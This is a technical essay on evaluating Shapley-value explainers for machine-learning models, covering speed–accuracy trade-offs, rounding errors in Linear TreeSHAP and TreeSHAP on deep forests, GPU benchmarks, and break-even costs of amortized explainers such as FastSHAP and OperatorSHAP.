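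We can calculate an interval for the geometric mean using logarithms. In base 2, the logarithms of the three ratios are 1, 2 and 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard error of 0.58. For three values, a 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way, from −0.48 to 4.48. As ratios, this is 0.71 to 22, which includes 1, so three inputs are too few to establish that A is slower. With 30 inputs and the same mean and spread, the interval would be 3.1 to 5.2.

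Across 18 combinations of tree model and batch size, Mohammadi and colleagues report that QuadraSHAP was 5.46 times faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP by geometric mean. The largest speedup was 62 times, and in one combination QuadraSHAP was slower by a factor of 1.37. Quoting only the largest speedup would be misleading. The average describes only the six models and three batch sizes that the researchers chose, so a confidence interval would not show how the methods compare on other models. An auditor with a fixed set of explanations to produce should use the ratio of total times instead, because the slowest inputs account for most of the running time.

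A ratio of times to equal error has uncertainty in both the errors and the times. The bootstrap can handle both:

1. Draw a new set of inputs at random from the ones tested, allowing repeats, and keep the results of all methods for each input together.
2. Recalculate both error–cost curves from the new set.
3. Read off the time at which each curve reaches the target, and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

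If a method misses the target in some repetitions, the researcher should report how often. Leaving those repetitions out would make a method whose error floor is close to the target look better than it is.

Timeouts cause a similar bias. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each method 300 seconds per input. PKeX-Shapley, an exact algorithm for kernel models, took 79.4 seconds with 1,000 features and returned nothing within the limit with 2,000. QuadraSHAP took 0.119 seconds with 2,000 features on the same processor, so it was at least 2,500 times faster. Recording 300 seconds as PKeX-Shapley's time would understate the difference, and dropping the inputs that timed out would hide it.

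Claims about the slowest explanations need far more data than claims about the average. MLPerf's rules calculate the number of queries needed to check a latency percentile $p$ within a margin $m$ as

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

where $z$ is 2.576 for 99% confidence. The margin is one-twentieth of the distance from $p$ to 100%. For the 90th percentile this requires 23,886 queries, and for the 99th it requires 262,742. At 0.36 seconds per explanation, run one after another, those would take about 2.4 hours and 26 hours. MLPerf also required five runs in the server scenario and reported the worst of them.

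## What goes wrong when only speed or only accuracy is reported?

Comparing explainers for tree ensembles by speed alone can be misleading, even though they are usually described as exact because they use a formula instead of sampling. Computers round the numbers they store, and some exact formulas magnify the rounding errors until the output is meaningless.

### How Linear TreeSHAP gains speed and loses precision

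For a given number of leaves, TreeSHAP's running time grows with the square of the tree's depth. *Linear TreeShap* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presented an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the depth and which needs no more memory than TreeSHAP. It computes Shapley values for the same game as the 2018 version of TreeSHAP, in which an input goes down both branches of a split on an absent feature, weighted by the number of training rows that took each branch.

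In this game, every leaf contributes a product. With all features absent, the product is $R$, the leaf's prediction times the share of training rows that reach it. Each present feature $j$ multiplies it by a factor $q_j$, which is zero if the input fails one of the leaf's conditions on that feature and at least 1 otherwise. Linear TreeSHAP represents a leaf with $m$ features on its path by the polynomial $G(y) = R\prod_j (q_j + y)$. The leaf's contribution to the Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

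$$\phi_i = \frac{q_i-1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{a_k}{\binom{m-1}{k}}$$

where $a_k$ is the coefficient of $y^k$ in $G(y)/(q_i+y)$.

For example, in the two-feature product game above, with factors 2 and 3, $R=1$ and $G(y) = (2+y)(3+y)$. Dividing by $2+y$ leaves $3+y$, whose coefficients, 3 and 1, are the values of the two coalitions that lack feature 1. Their average is 2, and multiplying by $q_1 - 1 = 1$ gives $\phi_1 = 2$, as before.

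The algorithm saves time by adding up the polynomials of neighbouring leaves and extracting the Shapley values from the sum. It also stores each polynomial's values at a fixed set of points, so it can multiply two polynomials by multiplying their values at each point rather than working coefficient by coefficient.

But the formula uses coefficients, so the algorithm has to convert the stored values back into them, and this step can magnify rounding errors. Suppose you want to recover a straight line from its values at 0.50 and 0.51. The slope is the difference between the values divided by 0.01, so an error of 0.001 in one value changes the slope by 0.1, a hundred times as much. Polynomials of high degree have a similar problem because their terms can have similar values. Between −1 and 1, for example, $y^{18}$ and $y^{20}$ never differ by more than 0.04, so a tiny change in the stored values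 can greatly increase one coefficient and decrease the other.

The condition number of the conversion measures how much it can magnify a relative error in the worst case. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) reports that this number grows exponentially with tree depth and exceeds 100,000 at depth 20. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so five may be wrong at that depth. If the growth continued at the same rate, no correct digits would be guaranteed beyond a depth of about 64. In the paper's tests, Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to $10^{15}$ times that of TreeGrad-Shap, the paper's own algorithm.

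Yu and colleagues call Linear TreeSHAP exact, which is true if a computer does no rounding. According to Li and colleagues, the public program departs from the published algorithm to limit rounding errors. It uses a separate matrix for each polynomial degree, which adds to the running time a term proportional to the cube of the tree depth. Limiting the errors therefore makes the program slower, and the running time stated for the algorithm doesn't apply to the program that people run.

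A low condition number doesn't guarantee a small error. Li and colleagues examined an earlier version of Linear TreeSHAP in which the condition number of the suspect step stayed below 100 even at depth 100. Its errors still grew out of control, probably because the algorithm repeats the step many times. Researchers therefore have to measure the error itself.

### Explaining forests of depth 100

Mohammadi and colleagues benchmarked QuadraSHAP on an ordinary processor against the SHAP library's TreeSHAP, two versions of FastTreeSHAP (a faster rewrite of TreeSHAP), Linear TreeSHAP and the shapiq package. The models were random forests of 100 or 300 trees that classified texts from five datasets, using 5,000 features based on the frequencies of words and word pairs. In four of the forests, the trees were up to 100 levels deep.

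The times below are milliseconds per text. The efficiency violations are orders of magnitude for the four deep forests.

| Method | Emotion | SMS spam | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | Violation, depth 100 | IMDb (depth 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | 341 | 176 | 1,707 | 773 | up to $10^9$ | 27.4 |
| FastTreeSHAP v1 | 326 | 166 | 1,621 | 740 | up to $10^9$ | 18.4 |
| FastTreeSHAP v2 | 326 | 166 | 1,618 | 740 | up to $10^9$ | over 300 s |
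| Linear TreeSHAP | 43.2 | 10.8 | 87.4 | 43.3 | $10^{186}$ to $10^{271}$ | 6.76 |
| shapiq | 1,650 | 1,930 | over 300 s | over 300 s | up to $10^{30}$ | 2,205 |
| QuadraSHAP | 11.3 | 9.68 | 60.5 | 27.3 | at most $10^{-13}$ | 3.75 |

Reporting only running time would make Linear TreeSHAP look like an impressive improvement, even though its output on the deep forests was unusable. It was 8 to 20 times faster than TreeSHAP on those forests and almost as fast as QuadraSHAP on SMS spam. A random forest classifier outputs a probability, so its attributions should add up to a number between −1 and 1. If they miss that total by $10^9$, the average error is 200,000 for each of the 5,000 features. Linear TreeSHAP's efficiency violations, which measure this gap, were far larger than $10^9$. QuadraSHAP was the only one of the six programs with usable output on the deep forests.

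Mohammadi and colleagues describe QuadraSHAP as two to four times faster than Linear TreeSHAP on these datasets, but the times in their table give ratios of 1.1 to 3.8. QuadraSHAP's main advantage here is its accuracy, which a table of times alone would leave out.

TreeSHAP's failure is more surprising because many researchers treat its output as the correct answer. Anyone who used it as the reference for these deep forests would have concluded that QuadraSHAP was very inaccurate. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) found that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32 on the paper's most difficult model. The paper explains that TreeSHAP computes each Shapley value by adding and subtracting very large terms that nearly cancel. For example, a computer that keeps seven digits stores both 1,000,000.4 and 1,000,000.1 as 1,000,000, so it calculates their difference as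 0 instead of 0.3.

Quadrature also evaluates a polynomial at fixed points, but it never recovers the coefficients. It multiplies positive factors at each point and combines the products using positive weights that add up to 1, so rounding errors stay small relative to each leaf's result.

Tests on small models can miss the problem. On synthetic data with 10 features, Linear TreeSHAP's violation was $6\times10^{-14}$ for a forest with 10 leaves but about 10 for a forest with 10,000. With 100 features and 100,000 leaves, it reached 700. In the last case, Linear TreeSHAP took 66.5 ms per input and TreeSHAP took 254 ms, so comparing only their times would have favored the wrong program.

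On the same synthetic forests, reporting only accuracy would have hidden a large difference in speed. Mohammadi and colleagues found that shapiq gave correct results there, so a table of errors would have shown it to be as accurate as QuadraSHAP. But with 100 features and 100,000 leaves, shapiq took 46.5 seconds per input, almost a thousand times as long as QuadraSHAP, which took 48 ms.

### What a tiny violation leaves open

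Attributions can have the correct total and still be wrong, like the estimate (5, 5, 5) in the three-feature game. QuadraSHAP's attributions miss the correct total by at most $10^{-13}$, which is good evidence that rounding errors are small, since large ones would be unlikely to cancel so precisely by chance. It is weaker evidence against systematic mistakes, which can leave the total correct.

Other checks cover some of this gap, but only for trees up to 24 levels deep. At depth 100, the total was the only check. QuadraSHAP and TreeGrad-Shap agreed to within $8.88\times10^{-15}$, but they use the same formula, so a mistake in it could affect both. GPUTreeSHAP, which uses TreeSHAP's older method, differed from QuadraSHAP by at most $7.26\times10^{-6}$, which Mohammadi and colleagues attribute to GPUTreeSHAP's lower numerical precision.

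### Speed claims on GPUs

*GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) reported that one GPU computed SHAP values up to 19 times faster than two 20-core processors, and pairwise interactions up to 340 times faster. The abstract calls the calculation exact and gives no error. The later measurement found an error of $7.26\times10^{-6}$ for moderately deep trees, which is too small to matter for most uses, such as explaining a bank's credit scores. But the program can't explain trees deeper than 32 levels, and the speed ratios don't show that limit.

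Quadrature-TreeSHAP uses eight quadrature nodes for every tree, however deep. On 12 models it was 1.06 to 10.59 times faster than TreeSHAP on a CPU, and it was 1.84 to 6.95 times faster than GPUTreeSHAP on a GPU.

Wettenstein and colleagues did report errors, but separately from these times. For the model with the deepest trees, they plotted the efficiency violation as they increased the depth limit, and saw no practical improvement beyond eight nodes. They also compared Python versions of Quadrature-TreeSHAP and TreeGrad-Shap on nine models and found a largest difference of $1.86\times10^{-11}$. That result doesn't apply to the faster programs in their speed tables, which return single-precision numbers and can't be expected to be accurate beyond about $10^{-7}$.

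Most of their models also provide little evidence about whether eight nodes are enough. Eight nodes give exact results if no path through a tree involves more than 16 different features, which is true of ten of the 12 models. Only the other two, with up to 18 and 48 features on a path, test the approximation.

Eight nodes can be too few for some leaves. Suppose a path tests 100 different features and the input fails every test, so every factor $q_j$ is zero. The integral for each feature is then $\int_0^1 (1-t)^{99}\,dt = 0.01$, but eight nodes give 0.0070, 30% too low. This usually does little harm because few training rows reach such a leaf. If one row in 10,000 does and the leaf predicts 1, the error in each attribution is only $3\times10^{-7}$. Eight nodes may therefore work well in practice, but a paper that fixes the number needs to report the error on the deepest trees that users are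 likely to have.

Mohammadi and colleagues' GPU benchmark compared QuadraSHAP with both programs. These are some of its median times, in milliseconds for a whole batch:

| Model | Inputs per batch | QuadraSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | GPUTreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tree, 16 features, 256 leaves | 1 | 0.41 | 1.33 | 2.41 |
| 1 tree, 16 features, 4,096 leaves | 10 | 1.56 | 30.6 | 7.26 |
| 1 tree, 16 features, 16,384 leaves | 10 | 1.95 | 121.8 | 22.3 |
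| 1 tree, 100 features, 4,096 leaves | 64 | 3.16 | 14.4 | 8.01 |
| 32 trees, 16 features, 128 leaves each | 64 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 5.69 |
| 32 trees, 100 features, 128 leaves each | 64 | 2.12 | 1.54 | 6.10 |

QuadraSHAP was faster than GPUTreeSHAP in all 18 combinations of model and batch size, with a geometric mean speedup of 5.13 times. Part of the speedup comes from the method, since quadrature avoids a running time that grows with the square of the tree depth. But GPUTreeSHAP also prepares the trees again in every call, while QuadraSHAP keeps them on the GPU.

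QuadraSHAP and Quadrature-TreeSHAP use the same formula, so comparing them measures only differences in their code. XGBoost, which runs Quadrature-TreeSHAP, prepares its data again in every call and divides the work by input and tree, while QuadraSHAP processes a whole level of the tree at a time.

Wettenstein and colleagues found Quadrature-TreeSHAP faster than GPUTreeSHAP on every model that both could explain, but in this benchmark it was 5.5 times slower on the single tree with 16,384 leaves. The two tests used different GPUs, but the amount of parallel work probably matters more. Wettenstein and colleagues explained 1,000 inputs at once, mostly with ensembles of many trees, whereas ten inputs and one tree give XGBoost only ten pieces of work to spread across the GPU. If a speed ratio is reported without its batch size, someone who explains one customer at a time could easily choose the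 slower program.

### Accuracy at unequal running times

Comparisons at equal numbers of samples can mislead in the opposite direction, because one estimator may take much longer per sample. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests on text classifiers, described above, KernelSHAP was usually more accurate than SamplingSHAP at 1,000 samples, but SamplingSHAP would probably be more accurate at equal time. We can infer this only because the study reports both errors and times. But it doesn't separate the time spent running the model from the time spent on KernelSHAP's regression, so a reader with a slower model can't tell whether KernelSHAP would still take so much longer.

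A count of coalitions also leaves out the work of fitting a surrogate. The Gaussian-process estimator from *ShapleyOG* repeats part of its calculation for every pair of quadrature nodes. With 20 nodes, there are 400 pairs, even if the estimator evaluates no additional coalitions.

Li and colleagues tested TreeGrad-Ranker, a method for ranking features in decision trees, but their main plots don't show its running time. They judged a ranking partly by how high the model's average output is as features are added from the top of the list. TreeGrad-Ranker doesn't try to approximate Shapley values, and it did clearly better than them on this measure. However, it took 100 optimisation steps with two passes through the tree in each, or 200 passes in total, while TreeGrad-Shap needs only about ten passes to compute the Shapley values for a tree of depth 20.

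A twentyfold increase in computation may be acceptable for one small tree, but an auditor with ten million decisions to explain would want to know about it. Plotting quality against the number of steps would show how much of the improvement remains with only five or ten steps.

### When one number is enough

Reporting only running time is enough if every method is accurate enough for users. To show this, an author should measure the largest difference between the methods' attributions, using the same programs and numerical precision as in the timed runs. The test should include the deepest trees or largest models covered by the speed claim. At least one method should use a different formula, since programs that share a formula can also share its mistakes.

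Mohammadi and colleagues' GPU benchmark comes close to this standard. They checked agreement in separate, untimed runs and found differences of less than $10^{-5}$ for every program. A user who tolerates an error of $10^{-5}$ and has trees no deeper than those tested can therefore choose by speed alone, but someone who needs $10^{-6}$ can't, because two of the programs exceed that error.

Reporting only accuracy is enough if the methods evaluate the same number of coalitions and running the model takes almost all the time. An author can show the second condition holds by reporting the fraction of each method's time spent outside the model. If the model runs take equally long for two methods, and the slower method spends a fraction $f$ of its time outside the model, then it takes at most $1/(1-f)$ times as long as the faster one. With $f = 5\%$, the ratio is at most about 1.05, which is too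 small to outweigh one method halving the other's error.

Researchers should measure $f$ at both the smallest and largest budgets, because a regression or surrogate may take a larger share of the time as the budget grows. The model runs must also take equally long, which depends on batching and the number of background rows. Researchers should also report the model's time per coalition, since $f$ will be larger for a faster model.

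## How are explainers trained in advance compared with methods that start afresh on each input?

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP take as long to explain a bank's millionth applicant as its first. An amortized explainer takes hours to train and then a few milliseconds per applicant, so which is faster overall depends on the number of applicants. The comparison also depends on the trained network's accuracy, because spending longer on an applicant doesn't improve the network's explanation.

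### How FastSHAP learns without reference values

The obvious way to train such a network is to compute accurate Shapley values for thousands of inputs and have the network imitate them. But that requires the very computation the network is supposed to avoid. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train the network on the values of random coalitions instead. A training step works like this:

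1. Pick an input $x$ at random, and a coalition $S$ with probability proportional to its KernelSHAP weight.
2. Run the network on $x$ and add up its attributions for the features in $S$.
3. Compare the sum with $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, and adjust the network to reduce the squared difference.

Over many steps, this minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

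where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $v_x$ is the game for input $x$. For a classifier, the loss also averages over the classes.

The network's raw attributions needn't have the correct total, so FastSHAP corrects them by spreading the gap equally over the $d$ features:

$$\hat\phi_i \leftarrow \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \textstyle\sum_j \hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

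As explained earlier, this correction never increases the mean squared error.

Minimising the loss also minimises the error in the attributions, so the loss needs no reference values. In the three-feature game, the six coalitions other than the empty and full ones are equally likely. The estimate (5, 5, 5) has a loss of 11, and the exact Shapley values (7.5, 6, 1.5) have a loss of 4.5, the minimum for attributions with the correct total. Interactions between the features keep this minimum above zero. The difference between the two losses, 6.5, equals the mean squared error of (5, 5, 5). With more features, the extra loss is proportional to the mean squared error rather than equal to it.

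However, researchers can't tell how accurate the network is from the training loss alone. A loss of 4.6 in this game would mean a mean squared error of 0.1, but calculating that error requires knowing the minimum loss. Researchers therefore still need reference values for a test set to measure accuracy, even though training needs none.

A single coalition gives little information about how to adjust the network, so Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 coalitions per input on tabular data and paired each coalition with its complement. They tested FastSHAP on census records with 12 features, news articles with 60 and company accounts with 96. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, but this comparison leaves out the evaluations used to train FastSHAP. The researchers measured accuracy against a long run of KernelSHAP, although the census data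 has only 4,096 coalitions per input, so enumerating them would have given exact values.

### Training on noisy estimates

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler approach, which trains a network to imitate estimates that are too noisy to serve as explanations themselves, such as those from a single random ordering of the features. This works because similar inputs tend to have similar attributions, so the network can average out the noise across them.

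If the estimates are unbiased, the expected training loss is the network's true mean squared error plus the variance of the estimates. In the three-feature game, an estimate from one ordering has a variance of 3.5, so a network with a true error of 0.1 would have an expected training loss of 3.6. Training can't change this variance, so reducing the expected loss reduces the true error by the same amount.

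Bias in the training estimates is more harmful, because the network learns it. A network that fits biased estimates perfectly has an error equal to their squared bias, however many examples it is trained on. Permutation sampling is unbiased, and KernelSHAP's bias shrinks as its budget grows. SGD-Shapley, which solves KernelSHAP's regression in a series of small adjustments, has a noticeable bias, so Covert and colleagues' theory predicts that a network trained on its output will learn the wrong attributions.

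Noise in the estimates only slows training. For a linear explainer trained on $T$ estimates, Covert and colleagues prove an upper limit on the remaining error that is roughly proportional to $(\sigma^2 + c)/T$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise and $c$ doesn't depend on it. This limit also suggests that a fixed number of orderings is best spread over as many inputs as possible. If $K$ orderings are divided into $k$ per estimate, there are $K/k$ estimates, each with noise $\sigma^2/k$, and the limit becomes roughly proportional to $(\sigma^2 + ck)/K$, which is lowest at $k=1$. One ordering for each of 10,000 inputs is therefore better than ten for each of 1,000. But the calculation ignores the time to run the network on each extra input, and real explainers aren't linear.

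Covert and colleagues report that their trained explainers were more accurate than separate estimates for each input when both used the same amount of computation. This is a fairer comparison than counting only the evaluations made after training. In data valuation, which assigns Shapley values to training examples, training an explainer generally became worthwhile with more than about 1,000 examples.

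According to Yang, the text-classification explainer discussed above also learned efficiently from 10% of the training examples, as measured by its rank correlation with the noisy 25-ordering estimates. In a separate test of how well explanations reflect the classifier's behaviour, it did better than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but worse than slower methods.

### The break-even number of inputs

Let $C$ be the set-up time for a trained explainer and $t_n$ the time it takes per input. Let $t_s$ be the time a sampler needs per input to reach the same error. For $n$ inputs, the explainer takes $C + nt_n$ in total and the sampler takes $nt_s$. The two are equal when

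$$n = \frac{C}{t_s - t_n}$$

With two hours of training, 0.4 seconds per input for the sampler and 0.002 seconds per input for the network, the two methods take the same total time at about 18,090 inputs (7,200/0.398).

The break-even number depends on how much error users will accept. If they accept four times the network's mean squared error, permutation sampling needs a quarter of the time, or 0.1 seconds, and the break-even number rises to about 73,500. If they need a smaller error than the network can reach, training it won't be worthwhile for any number of inputs.

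Set-up includes more than the final training run. Trying ten settings at two hours each would raise the break-even number to about 181,000. Most of the set-up work also has to be repeated whenever the explained model changes, so a bank that updates its credit model every month needs to reach the break-even number every month.

FastSHAP's default game also requires training a surrogate, a second network that predicts the model's output when some features are masked. One run of the surrogate replaces many runs of the model with different background rows, and the resulting game approximates the conditional one. If the sampler uses the same surrogate, as it did in most of Jethani and colleagues' tests, the surrogate adds the same training time to both methods. Their reference also used the surrogate, so the reported errors don't include the surrogate's own mistakes.

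A bank with fewer inputs than the break-even number might still prefer the trained explainer, because training can happen overnight, while a sampler takes 0.4 seconds as the clerk and applicant wait.

### OperatorSHAP on physical equations

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) extends FastSHAP to neural operators, which are networks that predict the solutions of physical equations from measurements on any grid. For example, a neural operator might take the temperatures across a metal plate and predict the temperature at one point half a second later. The features are the grid cells, and an explanation gives each cell's contribution to the prediction at the chosen point.

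FastSHAP's network works only for a fixed set of features, so every new grid would need its own explainer. OperatorSHAP instead outputs a density over space, which is integrated over each grid cell to get that cell's attribution. A single network can therefore explain predictions on both coarse and fine grids. Stiller and colleagues train it with FastSHAP's loss on grids of several sizes. As the grid gets finer, OperatorSHAP's training target approaches the Aumann–Shapley value.

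The running-time comparison used four equations with 256 grid cells and one thread of an Intel Xeon Platinum 8380 processor. Each time is a median over 10 inputs with three prediction points each. The competitors' budgets were raised in steps, up to 256 gradient steps for Integrated Gradients and 32,768 coalitions for KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR, a sampler that uses a fitted regression to reduce its noise. Accuracy was measured on 30 inputs as an R² for how well sums of attributions reproduce coalition values.

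The results depended heavily on the equation. On a reaction–diffusion equation, KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR needed 8,192 coalitions to match OperatorSHAP and took about 3,600 times as long. On the shallow-water equations, KernelSHAP needed 2,048 coalitions and took about 950 times as long. Integrated Gradients never matched OperatorSHAP in either case, but it needed only one or two steps to do so on the Burgers equation (a simple model of fluid flow) and the two-dimensional heat equation. Where it matched OperatorSHAP, it took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long.

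Integrated Gradients needs no training, so a ratio this small makes a trained explainer hard to justify. If the explainer takes 0.002 seconds per input and Integrated Gradients takes 0.0038, the explainer recovers its two hours of training only after four million inputs. OperatorSHAP has a clearer advantage when the model's gradients are unavailable or useless. Stiller and colleagues also explained yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a prediction passes a threshold. The gradient of such an outcome is zero almost everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gave every cell an attribution of zero.

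The ratios of 3,600 and 950 are less precise than they look, because every point is a single run and a budget between two tested settings might have been enough. The accuracy measure, R², also differs little between good and bad explanations when there are many features. On the Burgers equation with 1,024 cells, RegressionMSR had an R² of 0.960 and OperatorSHAP had 0.970, but their attributions had correlations of 0.24 and 0.90 with the reference, respectively. A small error in measuring R² could therefore greatly change the budget at which two methods seem to match.

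KernelSHAP had a different problem at small budgets. With 512 coalitions and 256 cells, its regression was nearly singular, so very different sets of attributions fitted the sampled coalitions almost equally well. Its R² fell below the range of the plot on three of the four equations. It failed similarly in the main accuracy tests on the Burgers equation. The errors below are the square root of the normalised error defined earlier.

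| Grid cells | Coalitions | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR | Integrated Gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 0.049 | 0.256 | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 0.317 | 0.805 | 0.094 | 0.195 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 28.1 | 1.357 | 0.317 | 0.480 |

KernelSHAP was twice as accurate as OperatorSHAP with 64 cells but useless with 1,024, where it had only two coalitions per feature. A comparison at that budget shows that KernelSHAP needs more coalitions, but not how much time a trained explainer saves over KernelSHAP run with enough of them.

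Some of the measured error probably comes from the reference values, which were computed by RegressionMSR with 300,000 model evaluations. On the two-dimensional heat equation with 256 cells, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients both had an error of 0.117, with almost identical spreads across the explanations. Two such different methods are unlikely to match this closely by chance, but noise in a shared reference would affect both equally.

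Training OperatorSHAP on a GPU took three to five hours for one-dimensional equations and six to eight hours for two-dimensional ones, excluding tuning and failed experiments. These times can't be used directly in the break-even formula, because the times per explanation were measured on a single CPU thread. Stiller and colleagues count model evaluations instead, and find that training breaks even after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the equation and the competing method.

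A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If training uses 256 coalitions for each of the 4,220 training inputs in each of 300 rounds, the maximum allowed, it takes about 324 million model evaluations. A competing method that needs 8,192 evaluations per explanation reaches that total after about 40,000 explanations. Both figures leave out the work of running and adjusting the explainer during training, so breaking even in hours would take more explanations. Stiller and colleagues acknowledge that few people outside industry need so many explanations of an unchanged model.

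### The BONES benchmark

BONES, Napolitano and Cagliero's benchmark, records training time and explanation time separately, as the break-even formula requires. Its tabular datasets are Monks (6 features), WBC (9), Magic (10), Census (12) and Credit (23), and its image datasets are ImageNette and Pet. Users can compare FastSHAP with exact computation, permutation-style sampling, two versions of KernelSHAP and three methods that use the explained network's structure or gradients. For images, it also includes ViT-Shapley, an amortized explainer for vision transformers.

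Napolitano and Cagliero conclude from the Monks data that neural methods consistently combine error and time better than traditional ones. This isn't strong evidence for training explainers in advance, because their "neural" group mixes FastSHAP with methods such as GradientExplainer, which need no training of their own. They also present the results in charts without a table of numbers, and the chart that combines error with time has axes marked only "low" and "high".

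The Monks dataset is also too small to need an amortized explainer. It has 432 rows and 64 coalitions per row, so computing 27,648 coalition values gives exact Shapley values for every row. The example code times methods on 100,000 inputs drawn from these rows, so most of the inputs must be repeats. Storing the 432 exact explanations and looking them up would be faster than any network and have no error.

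In another of the benchmark's charts, FastSHAP's total time stays almost flat as the number of inputs grows, because training takes up nearly all of it. This supports the form of the break-even formula, but not any particular break-even number. The example code for images uses FastSHAP's own output as the reference, which works for demonstrating the software but can't reveal FastSHAP's errors.

### Error floors and unfamiliar inputs

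A trained explainer's error floor can be high even on inputs like those in its training data. On a diffusion–sorption equation with 64 cells, OperatorSHAP's median error was 0.327, while KernelSHAP's was 0.014 with 1,024 evaluations. For a quarter of the explanations, OperatorSHAP's error was at least 0.773. A larger network or longer training might lower the floor, but would also increase the set-up time.

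Inputs unlike the training data can make the error much worse. Stiller and colleagues tested this by leaving one grid size out of training:

| Equation | Grid size left out | Error when trained on all sizes | Error with that size left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 256 cells | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Burgers | 1,024 cells | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Heat, two-dimensional | 256 cells | 0.129 | 0.203 |
| Heat, two-dimensional | 1,024 cells | 0.391 | 0.763 |

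On the heat equation, the explainer's error nearly doubled when the grid was finer than any it was trained on. Part of the increase may come from a network component sized for the coarser grids. On the Burgers equation, leaving a grid size out of training made almost no difference, so one successful test doesn't show that an explainer will work on new inputs elsewhere. These tests changed only the grid, so they don't cover other kinds of shift, such as a change in a bank's applicants during a recession.

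Checking that the attributions add up to the right total won't reveal such failures, because FastSHAP's correction forces them to. The gap before the correction isn't a reliable warning either. If training also includes the correction, as it did in Jethani and colleagues' tabular tests, the loss doesn't depend on the raw total, so the gap can be large even when the final explanation is accurate. A bank would need to run a sampler periodically on some recent applicants and compare its results with FastSHAP's.

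### Refining a network's output by sampling

Using a sampler to correct the network's attributions could lower the error floor, but the obvious way of doing this with permutation sampling gives the same estimates as sampling alone. Suppose the network returns (7, 6, 2) for the three-feature game, and the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives marginal contributions of (6, 6, 3). The estimated corrections are (−1, 0, 1), and adding them to the network's output gives (6, 6, 3) again. The network's attributions cancel out however many orderings the sampler draws, and they cancel out of KernelSHAP's regression too.

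Averaging the two results does help. Let the network have a mean squared error of $b^2$ and an unbiased sampler a mean squared error of $V$. The sampler's errors average zero and don't depend on the network, so the best weighted average gives the network a weight of $V/(b^2+V)$. Its error $e$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{e} = \frac{1}{b^2} + \frac{1}{V}$$

For example, in the earlier hypothetical comparison, F is a network with an error of 0.01, and P is a sampler with an error of $4/T$ after $T$ milliseconds. After 400 ms, P's error is also 0.01, and averaging the two outputs gives an error of 0.005. P alone would need 800 ms to reach that. Using F's output saves 400 ms of sampling whatever the target error. That is half the sampling time P alone would need for an error of 0.005, but only a tenth of the 4,000 ms it would need for an error of 0.001.

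The weights depend on an estimate of the network's error, and an average over familiar inputs may be far too low for an unusual one. If F's error on some applicant is really 0.1, giving its output half the weight after 400 ms produces an error of 0.0275, almost three times that of the sampler alone. Comparing the two sets of attributions offers some protection. If they differ by much more than the sampler's standard errors and the network's usual error can explain, it is safer to discard the network's output and keep sampling.

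## What have comparisons that report both found?

Gupte and Paparrizos (2025), in *Understanding the Black Box*, compared 17 strategies for estimating Shapley values on tabular data and eight rules for filling in absent features. According to a summary in DBScholar, an index of database papers, methods built for one type of model were more accurate and faster than methods that work on any model, and sampling-based methods miss interactions between features. A language model wrote the summary, so its wording may be imprecise.

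DBScholar lists 200 datasets for the study, while other descriptions list 100. This discrepancy has only a modest effect on the precision of the results. If one method beats another on 60% of datasets, the 95% interval for that figure is about ±10 percentage points with 100 datasets and ±7 with 200.

### Crossing estimators with replacement rules

Chen and colleagues had already separated these two choices in 2022, sorting 24 algorithms by how each removes features and how it then estimates the Shapley values. Gupte and Paparrizos tested the two choices experimentally. Their paper *ShapX Engine* describes companion software that runs the 17 approximations on regression and classification tasks, helps users choose a replacement rule and an estimator, and lets them upload their own data and models.

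Unsurprisingly, methods for one type of model did well. TreeSHAP, for example, computes attributions directly from the structure of the trees, so it has no sampling error. But such methods only help people who have the right type of model. A bank whose credit model is a neural network can't use TreeSHAP and needs to know which of the remaining methods is best. TreeSHAP's accuracy also depends on the software's arithmetic, since the method gave meaningless output on the forests of depth 100 described earlier.

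The claim that sampling misses interactions is harder to interpret, because permutation sampling does count them. In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 together produce a surplus of 3. The ordering 1, 2, 3 gives all of it to feature 2, because feature 2 arrives after feature 1, and the reverse ordering gives it all to feature 1. Averaging over many orderings splits the surplus correctly. With few orderings the split is noisy, which may be what the claim refers to. It may also refer to rules that draw values for absent features without regard to the present ones. Those rules ignore correlations in the data, which people often confuse with interactions in the model.

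Testing 17 estimators with each of eight replacement rules gives 136 combinations, and what can be learned from them depends on the reference used to measure error. In the two-feature example, scoring samplers of the marginal game against the conditional game adds 0.0625 to each error. Two samplers with true errors of 0.001 and 0.004 would then have measured errors only about 5% apart.

The alternative is to score each combination of estimator and replacement rule against exact values for that rule. This ranks the estimators fairly within each rule, but it can't show which rule is best, because each has a different correct answer. Averaging each estimator's scores across rules would also be misleading, because some combinations don't exist. The 2018 version of TreeSHAP, for example, has its own rule built in, so its average would cover different rules from those of other estimators.

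### Why the best estimator depends on the application

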